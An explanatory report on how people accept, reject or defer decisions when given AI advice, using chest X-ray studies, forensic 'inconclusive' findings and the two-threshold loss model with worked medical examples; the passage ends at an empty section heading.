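# Three-way human decisions with AI advice, and formal models of them

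## What it means to accept, reject or defer

A three-way decision has a third option besides yes and no. An emergency doctor who reads a chest X-ray, for example, can diagnose a collapsed lung (a pneumothorax), rule it out, or order a CT scan and decide when the scan comes back. Loan officers, journal editors and fingerprint examiners also make three-way decisions. In *A Theory of Three-way Decisions*, the computer scientist Yiyu Yao calls the options acceptance, rejection and noncommitment. A person turns to noncommitment when neither of the other two is possible.

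Many people now make such decisions with a recommendation from an AI system. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) had 231 emergency physicians in Türkiye each read 20 chest X-rays in an online survey. CT scans had confirmed a pneumothorax in ten of the patients and excluded it in the other ten. The physicians first read each X-ray without AI output and answered "yes", "no" or "not sure", where "not sure" meant ordering a CT. The survey then showed the same X-ray with the output of hChestXR and asked whether the physician would order a CT. hChestXR is commercial software that draws a box around a suspected pneumothorax and gives a confidence score from 1 to 100. The researchers included only X-rays that the software had read correctly.

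### The case and the advice

The doctor has to decide the case, which here means whether the patient has a pneumothorax, and what to do with the software's advice. The doctor can accept the case (decide yes), reject it (decide no) or defer (not decide yet). The doctor follows the advice by deciding as the software recommends, and overrides it by deciding the opposite way.

In ordinary language, "accept" can refer to the case or to the advice, since people speak of accepting a diagnosis and of accepting a recommendation. A doctor who rules out a pneumothorax on an X-ray that the software left unmarked has rejected the case but followed the advice.

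| Software's output | What the doctor does with the case | What the doctor does with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Box around a pneumothorax | Accepts (diagnoses it) | Follows |
| Box around a pneumothorax | Rejects (rules it out) | Overrides |
| Box around a pneumothorax | Defers (orders a CT) | Neither |
| No box | Accepts (diagnoses it) | Overrides |
| No box | Rejects (rules it out) | Follows |
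| No box | Defers (orders a CT) | Neither |

The "neither" entries apply only when the software's output concerns the diagnosis. If the software recommended a CT, ordering one would follow the advice. The software can also considerably influence a decision that counts as "neither". A doctor who first answered "no", then saw a box and ordered a scan has moved towards the software's output without yet accepting it. Cırıl and colleagues describe this as seeking confirmation, and consider it clinically rational because the box might be a false alarm.

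Researchers have no common vocabulary for accepting, rejecting and deferring. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) uses "advice acceptance" to mean following the advice, whatever it recommends. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) studies people who decline to answer, but uses "defer" to mean going along with the AI. Other researchers write that an algorithm "defers" when it leaves a case to a human. A sentence such as "participants deferred more often" can therefore have three different meanings.

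This confusion can also affect the data. In the X-ray survey, each answer to the second question combined a choice about the scan with a statement about the software's influence, for instance that the AI had made the physician drop the CT. Physicians whom the box had persuaded to order a CT had no answer that fitted. In 1,395 of the 4,620 pairs of answers (30.2%), the second answer did not fit the first. Some physicians diagnosed a pneumothorax on the unmarked X-ray, then said that the AI had made them drop a CT they had never requested. Separate questions about the scan and the software's influence would probably have avoided much of this.

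### Three kinds of deferral, and who pays for them

*Withholding judgement* means giving no answer and taking no further step. Marcoccia and colleagues asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline to answer. In some versions of the experiment, a right answer earned ten cents, a wrong one lost ten cents, and declining earned nothing. Participants who declined gave up the ten cents that a right answer would have earned them. Outside the laboratory, somebody else is usually waiting for the answer, and much of the loss from withholding it falls on that person.

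*Getting more information* means taking a step that should make the case easier to decide. A CT scan is the standard example. Cırıl and colleagues list its drawbacks as radiation, expense, a longer stay and a more crowded emergency department. The patient is exposed to the radiation and waits longer, and the crowding affects other patients. Little of this directly affects the doctor who orders the scan, so a deferral that suits the doctor may be bad for the department.

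*Passing the case on* means handing the decision to another person, such as a radiologist. This takes up the second person's time, may add a delay, and is possible only if there is a second person. On night shifts in Turkish emergency departments, a general practitioner or a trainee may be the only one there to decide. Some organisations could make the hand-over automatic. In the scheme from *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a person and an AI each decide on the case. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. Because a rule passes the case on and the first person never chooses to defer, results from such schemes are much more informative about how accurate a second opinion is than about when people ask for one.

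The kinds can overlap. For example, a doctor who orders a CT scan and leaves a radiologist to read it does two of them at once.

### What does not count as deferral

AI abstention is the nearest neighbour. Wolczynski and colleagues define it as an AI's ability to abstain from giving a response, as when software offers no recommendation on an unclear film. Deferral is something the person does. A doctor can diagnose a pneumothorax on the spot after the software has abstained, and can order a CT after the software has produced a very confident box. (An unmarked film in the X-ray survey was no abstention, since the missing box meant "no pneumothorax". Software that also left a film unmarked when it abstained would leave the doctor unable to tell the two apart.)

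Deferring also differs from being indifferent. A doctor who orders a CT before deciding cares a great deal about which way the case goes, while someone who is indifferent does not and would not pay for a test to find out.

Social judgement theory, which the psychologists Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland set out in 1961, divides a person's attitude to an issue into three ranges of opinion. The latitude of acceptance holds the positions the person finds acceptable, the latitude of rejection holds those the person finds objectionable, and the latitude of noncommitment holds those on which the person takes no side. Researchers found the ranges by asking people to sort statements into piles. The labels for the ranges are almost the same as Yao's, but noncommitment is an attitude, often close to indifference, whereas deferral is an action with drawbacks. Sherif and his colleagues held that people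 who care deeply about an issue have little or no latitude of noncommitment, but a doctor who cares deeply about not missing a pneumothorax may be more willing to defer and order the scan.

Deferring is itself a decision, so delay with no plan to decide is not deferral either. A loan application that sits on a desk for a month because nobody has opened it has the drawbacks of waiting, but nobody has weighed them. In *Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said to Be?*, Biedermann, Bozza and colleagues (2019) treat "inconclusive" as a decision too, one of three conclusions from which a forensic examiner must choose. Someone who gets even a bare "I don't know" learns that no answer is coming and can look elsewhere.

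### Belief and loss

Whether it makes sense to defer depends on belief and loss. Belief is the probability the person assigns to the case being a "yes" case. A doctor who thinks that one in five patients with a film like this one has a pneumothorax holds a belief of 20%. Loss measures how bad an action is, given what the case truly is. With three actions and two possible truths, the doctor's problem has six losses. Sending a patient home has a large loss if the patient has a pneumothorax, because the condition can worsen quickly until the circulation fails, and zero loss if the patient doesn't. A CT scan has some loss in either case.

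Biedermann and colleagues use utility, which measures how good an outcome is and is the opposite of loss. They insist on assigning it to outcomes, never to a decision alone. The loss from ruling out an illness, for example, depends on whether the patient is ill. Nobody knows that when deciding, so a person can only weight each possible loss by how likely they believe it is. The two-threshold model turns this weighting into two cut-offs on belief, and the person defers when their belief falls between them. Two doctors with the same belief can therefore reasonably act differently if their losses differ, for example because one of them works two hours from the nearest scanner.

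Beliefs can also be poorly calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities don't match how often the event occurs. If a doctor is well calibrated, about a fifth of the patients to whom she gives a 20% chance of pneumothorax will turn out to have one. hChestXR highlights scores of 50 and above as high-probability findings, but a score of 50 is a 50% probability only if half the films with that score show a pneumothorax. Calibration also depends on the mix of cases. Half the patients in the X-ray survey had a pneumothorax, far more than in an ordinary emergency department, so a physician who adjusted to the survey's films would expect too many on the next shift.

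### Hard cases

One of the film questions asked for the colour of a turtle. Marcoccia and colleagues counted a hedged guess, such as "green?", as an answer. They counted blanks, statements such as "I don't know" and random typing as withheld judgement. Counting hedged guesses as answers is sensible, because a guess can be right or wrong and a blank cannot. Counting random typing as withheld judgement is more doubtful, because some of it may come from participants who had stopped paying attention, which is not deferral in any useful sense. In a hospital, what the doctor does next determines how to classify a hedged judgement. "Probably a pneumothorax" is an acceptance if the doctor starts treatment, and a deferral if the doctor writes it on a CT request.

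When a journal editor asks for revisions, the paper itself changes, whereas sending it to another reviewer only adds information about the same paper. If the editor will publish once the authors have corrected a few references, "revise" is in substance a conditional acceptance. If the new version will be reviewed again with the outcome still open, "revise" is a deferral, and most of the burden falls on the authors, as months of work.

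*The forensic "inconclusive".* A fingerprint examiner compares a mark from a crime scene with a suspect's print and reports an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result. The US Department of Justice uses "inconclusive" when the examiner can neither identify nor exclude a common source. The examiner is then clearly withholding judgement. *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024) argues that such a result is neither correct nor an error, because it asserts nothing about where the mark came from. The paper also warns against judging methods by their errors alone, since a method that always returned "inconclusive" would have an error rate of 0% but be useless.

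The court, however, must reach a verdict on the evidence it has, and the examiner's deferral is final for that purpose. *Do inconclusive forensic decisions disadvantage the innocent?* (2024) reports two experiments, with 492 and 1,002 participants, in which a forensic expert testified to a match, a non-match or an inconclusive result. Legal judgements after an inconclusive result were about the same as those with no forensic evidence (an average difference of 0.07 standard deviations), but clearly more incriminating than those after a non-match (a difference of 0.62 standard deviations).

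Biedermann and colleagues give an inconclusive result the same value whether or not the suspect left the mark, on the ground that its recipients will take it as neutral. The experiments support this assumption about recipients. The equal value is harder to defend, because when an examiner defers by reporting an inconclusive result, an innocent suspect whom the examiner could have excluded loses evidence that would have helped.

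### Advice before or after the first judgement

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means overriding correct advice. The software in the X-ray survey made no mistakes, so only under-reliance could occur. This rules out Cırıl and colleagues' suggestion that some of the mismatched answers came from physicians who dropped a correct judgement after incorrect AI output.

How well an experiment can measure either failing depends on when it shows the advice. Many experiments use the judge-advisor design, which *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes in three steps: the person makes a first judgement, sees the AI's advice, and makes a final decision. Comparing the first judgement with the final decision shows what changed after the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found that 20 used this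 kind of sequence. Four showed the advice from the start, and some of these also included a sequential version.

Without a record of the doctor's first judgement, made before seeing the advice, agreement is easy to mistake for reliance. Suppose the software misses a small pneumothorax and the doctor rules it out too. Traditional scoring counts this as over-reliance, although the doctor might have missed it alone. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues introduced an approach that scores only the cases in which the first judgement and the advice differ, so it requires a record of the first judgement.

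Neither approach accounts for deferral. Raees and Papangelis list eight combinations, in which the first judgement, the advice and the final decision are each right or wrong. If people can also defer at both the first judgement and the final decision, there are 18. A doctor who defers by ordering a CT scan has not over-relied on the recommendation if it was wrong, or strictly overridden it if it was right, though in the second case the scan may have been unnecessary.

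One drawback of asking for a first judgement is that people may skip that step at work. hChestXR analyses each film as it reaches the hospital's image system and shows its box on the same screen, so a doctor on shift may never look at the film without the box. Marcoccia and colleagues did not ask for a first judgement, but compared people who had AI advice with people who had none. That design is closer to ordinary use and shows how much advice changes a group's rate of deferral, but it cannot identify who would have deferred without advice. The timing of the advice also matters when a case goes to someone else. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares a person who revises a judgement after seeing the AI's advice with a second person who breaks the tie independently, and only the second person's judgement is uninfluenced by the advice.

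## The two-threshold model: when deferring costs least

Yiyu Yao and colleagues built the two-threshold model, which has two cut-offs on belief, an acceptance threshold α and a rejection threshold β. To minimise expected loss, a person accepts the case if their belief is at or above α, rejects it if their belief is at or below β, and otherwise defers. Both thresholds can be calculated from the losses with simple algebra. *Three-way Investment Decisions with Decision-theoretic Rough Sets* (Liu, Yao and Li, 2011) sets out this algebra in full for investors in oilfields.

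The same algebra applies to a doctor who suspects a disease. The doctor can treat the patient now (accept), send the patient home (reject), or order a scan and decide when the result arrives (defer). The table gives the six losses.

| Action | Patient has the disease | Patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Accept (treat) | a₁ = 0 | a₀ = 20 |
| Defer (scan) | d₁ = 5 | d₀ = 5 |
| Reject (send home) | r₁ = 100 | r₀ = 0 |

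The six numbers are illustrative, and multiplying them all by ten would not change which choice has the lowest expected loss. We assume for now that the scan is always right, so its loss is 5 whatever the truth is.

### From six losses to two thresholds

The expected loss of an action is the average of its loss if the patient has the disease and its loss if the patient doesn't, weighted by how likely the doctor thinks each case is. Here p is the probability the doctor gives to the patient having the disease, based on everything the doctor has seen so far, including any AI advice.

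| Action | Expected loss | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀ | 20(1 − p) |
| Defer | p·d₁ + (1 − p)·d₀ | 5 |
| Reject | p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₀ | 100p |

At a belief of 50%, the expected loss is 10 for treating, 5 for scanning and 50 for sending the patient home, so the doctor should scan. At 90%, treating is best, with an expected loss of 2. At 2%, sending the patient home is best, also with an expected loss of 2.

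The acceptance threshold is the belief at which accepting and deferring are equally good. Setting their expected losses equal and collecting terms gives

(1 − p)(a₀ − d₀) = p(d₁ − a₁)

and solving for p gives

α = (a₀ − d₀) / ((a₀ − d₀) + (d₁ − a₁)).

In the example this is 15 / (15 + 5), or 0.75. The same steps for deferring and rejecting give

β = (d₀ − r₀) / ((d₀ − r₀) + (r₁ − d₁)),

which is 5 / (5 + 95), or 0.05.

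A doctor without a scanner has to choose between treating and sending home. Those two are equally good at a belief that Liu and colleagues call γ:

γ = (a₀ − r₀) / ((a₀ − r₀) + (r₁ − a₁)).

Here γ is 20/120, or 1/6. Without a scanner, the doctor sends home a patient at 10% and treats a patient at 60%. With one, the doctor scans both.

The loss from missing the disease, r₁, does not appear in the formula for α because a doctor whose belief is near α is choosing between treatment and a perfect scan, and neither option results in a missed case. If r₁ were 1,000 instead of 100, β would drop to 0.5% but α would stay at 75%.

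Liu and colleagues worked through eight types of oilfield, using profit (revenue minus cost) in place of loss. An investor could invest, decline, or pay for further analysis. Suppose each field has a 0.45 probability of holding oil. The second type of field has thresholds of 0.17 and 0.40, so the investor should invest. The fifth has thresholds of 0.38 and 0.46, so the investor should pay for further analysis. The seventh has thresholds of 0.62 and 0.65, so the investor should decline, mainly because the money would earn so much elsewhere if the field were dry. The case study shows how to calculate the thresholds but does not test whether real investors choose this way.

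### When a deferral region exists

Whatever the truth, the loss from deferring must be at least that of the right decision and less than that of the wrong one: a₁ ≤ d₁ < r₁ and r₀ ≤ d₀ < a₀. A scan with a loss of 25 would break this condition. Treating has a loss of at most 20, even when the patient is healthy, so treating everybody would be better than scanning everybody.

A deferral region also needs β to be below α, which happens when

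(d₁ − a₁)(d₀ − r₀) < (r₁ − d₁)(a₀ − d₀).

The left side multiplies the two amounts by which deferring is worse than deciding correctly, one for a sick patient and one for a healthy patient. The right side multiplies the two amounts by which deferring is better than deciding wrongly. In the example, the left side is 5 × 5 = 25 and the right side is 95 × 15 = 1,425, so there is ample room for deferral. (Liu and colleagues print this inequality the other way round, which would put β above α. Their formulas and their oilfields fit the direction given here.)

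A scan can have a smaller loss than either error and still not be worth ordering. Suppose its loss is 18, which is below both 20 and 100. No deferral region exists, because 18 × 18 = 324 is more than 82 × 2 = 164. The doctor has most to gain from a scan at a belief of 1/6, where treating the patient and sending them home both have an expected loss of about 16.7. At any other belief, at least one of these options has a lower expected loss, so the doctor should never defer if the scan's loss is more than 16.7. When correct decisions have no loss and the scan is perfect, this limit is the product of the two error losses divided by their sum, here 2,000/120.

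### What goes into the loss of deferring

The loss of deferring varies because it is the loss from the test or delay plus the expected loss of deciding afterwards. A doctor who orders a scan, for example, still has to decide when the result comes back, and may decide wrongly. Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, studied the general form of this problem, in which a person can stop and act at each stage or sample more information, which adds to the loss.

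With a perfect scan, the expected loss of deciding afterwards is zero. Suppose instead that the scan finds the disease in 90% of sick patients (its sensitivity) and is clear in 90% of healthy ones (its specificity), and that the doctor treats after a positive result and sends the patient home after a negative one. One sick patient in ten goes home untreated, so d₁ rises to 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 15. One healthy patient in ten gets needless treatment, so d₀ rises to 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 7. The formulas then give β = 7/92 ≈ 0.076 and α = 13/28 ≈ 0.464.

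The deferral region has shrunk at both ends, but much more at the top. A patient with a 60% chance of being sick is well inside the region for a perfect scan. With the imperfect scan, the expected loss of scanning this patient is 11.8, compared with 8 for treating immediately, because a false negative would send a probably sick patient home.

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived these thresholds in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They called the lower one the testing threshold and the upper one the test-treatment threshold, and recommended testing only between them. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, restate the formulas in terms of a test's sensitivity, specificity and cost. The restated formulas give the same 0.076 and 0.464 for the scan above. Pauker and Kassirer's model is Yao's model with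 the loss of deferring calculated for one test.

Pauker and Kassirer had started in 1975 with a single threshold for treating when no further test is available. In *The threshold model revisited* (2018), Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues write it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. With B = 100 and H = 20, the threshold is 1/6, the same as γ. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes the later model as splitting this threshold into two when an imperfect test is available.

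The table shows the deferral region for scans of different cost, with the error losses still at 100 and 20.

| Cost of the scan | Perfect scan | Scan with 90% sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 100% | 2.2% to 64.3% |
| 5 | 5% to 75% | 7.6% to 46.4% |
| 10 | 10% to 50% | 13.0% to 28.6% |
| 15 | 15% to 25% | None |
| 17 | None | None |

An imperfect scan is useless for some patients, even if it is free. If the doctor's initial belief is above 64.3%, a negative result would still leave it above 1/6, so the doctor would treat whatever the scan showed. *DECIDE-Lab*, a framework for choosing laboratory tests, includes a proof that in treat-or-not decisions, better sensitivity or specificity has value only where different results lead to different actions. The most a doctor should pay is also lower for the imperfect scan (13.3) than for the perfect one (16.7).

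The same sum applies to other kinds of deferral. When a doctor passes a case to a radiologist, the total expected cost of deferring is the cost of the hand-over plus the expected loss from the radiologist's mistakes.

### Deferring more than once

The calculation so far allows one scan, after which the doctor must decide. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), by the statistician Abraham Wald, covers the case in which a person can keep deferring. After every observation, the tester can accept the hypothesis, reject it or make one more observation. Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis had encountered the problem during the Second World War as analysts at the US government's Statistical Research Group at Columbia University.

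In this setting, the loss from deferring now depends on the loss from deferring later, because the person may defer again after the next observation. QuantEcon's online lecture *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald’s Problem* shows how to calculate it. The loss from deferring is the cost of one more observation, c, plus the expected loss from choosing as well as possible after that. The calculation starts by setting this loss to zero at every belief, then recalculates it repeatedly from this formula until the values stop changing.

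The result is again a pair of thresholds with one deferral region between them. This needs proof because the loss of deferring is now a curve in belief, which could cross the lines for rejecting and accepting several times. QuantEcon proves that the curve equals c at beliefs of 0 and 1 and is concave, which means that it never falls below a straight line drawn between two of its points. The expected loss of rejecting starts at zero, below the curve, and rises in a straight line, so it can cross the curve only once. The same holds for accepting, starting from the other end. As before, with error losses of 100 and 20, even one observation is not worth making if it costs 16.7 or more.

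In the lecture's example, each kind of error costs 25 and each observation costs 1.25. The person stops when belief falls to 0.256 or rises to 0.794. In 500 simulated runs starting from a belief of 0.5, the person made 2.82 observations on average and decided correctly 80% of the time. Doubling the cost of an observation led to fewer observations and more mistakes.

Wald set his thresholds on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observations under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. For a given starting belief, these are equivalent to thresholds on belief. The two belief thresholds in the example correspond to likelihood ratios of 0.34 and 3.85. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates as low as Wald's needs fewer observations on average.

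That proof assumes an endless supply of observations that are independent of one another once the truth is fixed, which doctors rarely have. A second scan on the same machine may well repeat the first one's mistake, and it then adds much less than Wald's calculation implies. Böttcher and Felder make the same independence assumption for series of different tests, but acknowledge that results may be correlated in practice.

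### Equal errors: Chow's rule

Engineers who built pattern-recognition systems developed a simpler version of the model, which Chow set out in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Unlike in this report, "reject" there means that the system assigns no class to a pattern, which this report calls AI abstention. The same arithmetic applies to a person who defers.

Chow's rule follows from Yao's formulas when both errors are equally bad. Let a correct decision cost 0, either error 1, and deferral t. Then

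α = (1 − t) / ((1 − t) + t) = 1 − t

β = t / (t + (1 − t)) = t.

A person should therefore defer whenever neither answer has a probability of at least 1 − t. Deferring can be the best choice only if t is below one half, because tossing a coin has an expected loss of one half. With more than two possible answers, the person defers when none has a probability of at least 1 − t.

The rule also links the number of deferrals to the number of errors. A case right at the threshold has probability t of getting a wrong answer, so answering another 1% of cases at that point adds errors equal to t × 1% of all cases. Chow pointed out that the error rate can therefore be calculated from the deferral rates alone, without checking the answers. This calculation fails if the probabilities are poorly calibrated.

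A single confidence cut-off, such as "get a second opinion whenever you are less than 95% sure", is Chow's rule with t = 0.05. It suits the doctor in the example only if needless treatment is as bad as missing the disease. With the original losses of 20 for needless treatment and 100 for missing the disease, a doctor who followed it would scan a patient with an 85% chance of disease, for a loss of 5, when treating immediately has an expected loss of only 3.

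### Rough sets and finer information at each step

The full name of Yao's model is decision-theoretic rough sets. The computer scientist Zdzisław Pawlak introduced rough set theory, which is about classifying objects from incomplete descriptions. Suppose a hospital's records contain only each patient's age group and X-ray finding. Patients with the same two entries form a group because nobody can use the records to distinguish them. If every past patient in the group had the disease, the group belongs to the positive region. If none did, it belongs to the negative region. Otherwise it belongs to the boundary region.

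Pawlak's original version corresponds to α = 1 and β = 0, so one exception among a thousand patients puts the whole group in the boundary region. These are also the thresholds for a scan that is perfect and free. Yao and colleagues instead used losses to decide how many exceptions to tolerate. With α = 0.75, a group in which 32 of 40 patients had the disease is in the positive region, and a doctor would accept. Belief here is the proportion of past cases with the disease, though Liu and colleagues say that other methods may estimate it more accurately.

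Rough sets also suggest describing the members of the boundary region in more detail and trying again. *Granular Computing and Sequential Three-Way Decisions* (Yao, 2013) turned this into a procedure that begins with a coarse description of every object and accepts or rejects the clear cases. Only the deferred objects go on to the next step, where a finer description is available. The last step doesn't allow deferral, so every object ends up accepted or rejected. Yao suggests a higher α and a lower β in the early steps, because a deferred object will get a better-informed decision later.

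Whether such a sequence is worthwhile depends on how many cases the early steps settle. Suppose an X-ray costs 1 and a scan costs 5. Scanning 100 patients costs 500. X-raying them all first and scanning only the 30 unclear cases costs 250. But if 90 cases are unclear, the sequence costs 550, which is more than scanning everyone at the start. Yao counts this cost of the process separately from the cost of wrong decisions, and notes that a cheaper process tends to produce worse decisions.

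Each of Yao's steps can have its own kind of information, its own cost and its own thresholds, whereas Wald's observations are all of one kind. This flexibility means somebody has to choose the number of steps and all the thresholds, which Yao leaves as an open problem. *A three-way approach for protein function classification* (Ur Rehman, Azam and colleagues, 2017) applied three-way rules to yeast proteins with increasing amounts of biological information. As the information increased, the rules deferred fewer proteins, while accuracy stayed about the same. A computer made all of these classifications, so the result supports the procedure but provides little evidence about how people defer.

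### Where the losses come from

Liu and colleagues say that estimating losses is a main difficulty in applying the model. Research on medical thresholds supports this. In *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?*, Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of setting a single threshold, the risk of a blood clot at which a hospital patient should get preventive blood thinners. They used the records of 47,889 patients and a survey of 214 doctors. A formal decision analysis gave a threshold of 1% if it included financial costs and 0.3% if it did not. Two statistical methods gave 0.9% and 1.5%. The typical surveyed doctor considered 5% to be high risk, but the doctors' actual prescribing implied a threshold of 1.25%. Depending on the method, the share of patients classed as high risk ranged from less than 4% to 100%.

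Part of this spread has little to do with losses. For example, one of the statistical methods picks the threshold that best separates patients who get clots from those who do not, regardless of how bad a clot or a bleed is. The gap between what doctors said and what they did is a bigger problem for the model, because it suggests that asking people about their losses may not reveal the losses they act on. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* also reports no consensus on how best to determine the treatment threshold, which it says varies with how ill the patient is and how much weight individual doctors and patients give each risk.

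Djulbegovic and colleagues say that clinicians have made little use of the threshold model because its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from those used in practice. They suggest that the original model left out the patient's values, and they add a weight for how much the patient minds harm from treatment compared with harm from the disease. In their version, doubling this weight doubles the threshold. They also warn against counting an outcome twice. For example, when doctors treat a patient to prevent another blood clot, the new clot is both the disease whose probability they estimate and a harm counted in the losses. They propose treating the underlying condition as certain and setting a threshold on the risk of the new clot.

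The thresholds can be set without knowing all six losses, because both formulas contain only differences between losses. *Probabilistic model criteria with decision-theoretic rough sets* works with these differences directly. Each threshold depends only on the ratio of two differences, so a doctor could set β by saying how many similar patients they would scan to find one with the disease. An answer of 20 means a β of 5%. Such questions are easier to understand than abstract losses, but the answers can still vary widely. When Mittman and colleagues asked doctors how many patients they would treat to prevent one clot, the answers ranged from 1 to 1,000, even after the researchers had removed two outliers.

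Other researchers have looked for better ways of asking, or for ways to avoid asking. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* tries to obtain thresholds from clinicians' intuitive weighing of harm and benefit. Game-theoretic rough sets, one of the methods that Ur Rehman and colleagues used, set the thresholds by trading off measures of classification performance. This removes the need for losses, but it also leaves out how bad each error is for the people affected, which was the reason for using losses.

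A more modest reply is to give each loss as a range. *Decision-theoretic rough sets-based three-way approximations of interval-valued fuzzy sets* (2014) replaces single losses with intervals, and offers a way to convert these back into single numbers when calculating thresholds. The intervals can also be used directly. If the doctor can say only that the loss from a perfect scan is between 4 and 8, β lies between 4% and 8% and α between 60% and 80%. The doctor can then safely send home patients below 4%, scan those between 8% and 60%, and treat those above 80%. The exact loss matters only for patients between 4% and 8% or between 60% and 80%, so a hospital could concentrate on deciding what to do with them.

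### How well founded the belief is

Two doctors might both put a patient's risk at 4%, one from the records of thousands of similar patients and the other from a rough guess. Under the model, both send the patient home. This seems wrong, because knowing much less would seem to give the second doctor more reason to wait.

The model's answer is defensible for the choice between treating, scanning and sending home. Expected loss is linear in the estimated risk, so only the average estimate matters. Suppose the second doctor thinks the true risk for such patients is either 0% or 8%, with equal probability. The average is 4%, so sending the patient home still has an expected loss of 4, compared with 5 for the scan.

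The difference between the doctors matters when they can defer in another way. Suppose either could phone a colleague who knows the true risk, adding a loss of 0.5. The first doctor would learn nothing new and should not call. The second doctor would learn either that the risk is 0%, and send the patient home at no loss, or that it is 8%, and order the scan for a loss of 5. With the call, the second doctor's expected loss is 0.5 + 2.5 = 3, below the 4 without it. The model can therefore account for a poorly founded belief, but only if the loss of deferring reflects what the person could still find out, rather than being fixed at 5.

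This defence assumes that the guess is right on average. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when the probabilities are inaccurate, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and deferrals. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports better results on remote-sensing images. Setting these thresholds takes many cases with known answers. An image-recognition system usually has them, but an individual doctor may never learn what happened to most of the patients sent home.

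A doctor who distrusts any single figure could also state the probability as a range. A range of 3% to 12% includes the example's β of 5%, so the thresholds alone do not determine what to do. Scanning has an expected loss 2 higher than sending the patient home if the true probability is 3%, and 7 lower if it is 12%. A cautious doctor would scan to avoid the larger possible regret, but this is an extra rule that does not follow from minimising expected loss.

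## How AI advice enters the model

AI advice can change a three-way choice by changing the person's belief or their thresholds. It can change the belief because it is evidence about the case, which makes a "yes" more or less probable. It can change the thresholds by making some errors feel worse or more blameworthy than others. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a 3% chance of having the disease, which is below the 5% rejection threshold, but orders a scan after the software flags the X-ray. The flag may have raised the doctor's belief above 5%. Or the belief may have stayed at 3%, while fear of blame for ignoring a flag pushed the threshold below 3%. The patient's record would be the same in both cases, and only a statistical analysis of many such choices can distinguish the two explanations.

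### Belief change

Suppose the software is right about 90% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones. It then flags 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. A flag is nine times as likely for a sick patient as for a healthy one, so its likelihood ratio is 9. An unflagged film has a likelihood ratio of 10%/90%, or 1/9.

Updating a belief is easiest with odds, which are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease:

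new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

At a belief of 10%, the odds are 0.10/0.90, or 1/9. A flag multiplies them by 9, which gives odds of 1 and a belief of 50%. The table shows the same calculation for four patients, with the thresholds from the earlier example (β = 0.05 and α = 0.75).

| Belief before the advice | After a flag | After no flag |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (reject) | 22% (defer) | 0.3% (reject) |
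| 10% (defer) | 50% (defer) | 1% (reject) |
| 50% (defer) | 90% (accept) | 10% (defer) |
| 90% (accept) | 99% (accept) | 50% (defer) |

In the first row, the flag is probably a false alarm, since 78% of such patients are healthy. A doctor who confused "right 90% of the time" with "90% likely to be sick" would treat this patient immediately. No flag from this software should turn a rejection straight into an acceptance, because moving a belief from 5% to 75% takes a likelihood ratio of 57. An AI equally accurate on sick and healthy patients reaches that ratio only if it is right more than 98% of the time.

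The same numbers show how often a doctor who updates correctly would order a scan, and at what expected loss.

| Belief before the advice | Patients scanned without advice | Patients scanned with advice | Expected loss without advice | Expected loss with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 12% | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 100% | 18% | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 0% | 18% | 2.0 | 1.1 |

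The advice reduces expected loss for all four patients, but it increases scanning for two of them and reduces it for the other two. A hospital whose patients mostly resemble the one in the first row should expect more scans after it installs the software. Researchers therefore can't judge from a change in the deferral rate alone whether people are using advice well. They also need to know what people believed beforehand and how accurate the advice was.

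Some software gives a score instead of a flag. A calibrated score already includes how common the disease was among the patients used for calibration, so a doctor should not multiply their prior odds by the score's odds. The doctor should instead multiply by the likelihood ratio, which is the score's odds divided by the odds of the disease in that group. If 10% of those patients had the disease, a score of 50% has a likelihood ratio of 9, the same as the flag above.

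Advice can also change a belief a great deal without changing the decision. A flag raises the second patient's probability from 10% to 50%, but the doctor would order a scan at either probability. Like a test, advice has value only if it could change the action. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves this for any finite number of actions. The software is worth consulting about the second patient only because the doctor would have cancelled the scan if the film had come back unmarked.

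If the scan's loss were 1 instead of 5, the thresholds would be 1% and 95%. The doctor would then do the same thing with this patient whether the AI flagged the film or left it unmarked, so the advice would have no value. The smaller the loss from deferring, the less there is to gain from advice beforehand.

Shah and colleagues tested the idea on chest X-rays with the roles reversed, so that an AI's prediction came first and a radiologist's reading was the new information. They paired each of five radiologists with each of five findings and allowed two actions. They estimated that the reading would sometimes change the best action in all 25 pairs when the threshold was 1/2, but in only seven when it was 5/6, although the readings were the same.

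### Threshold change

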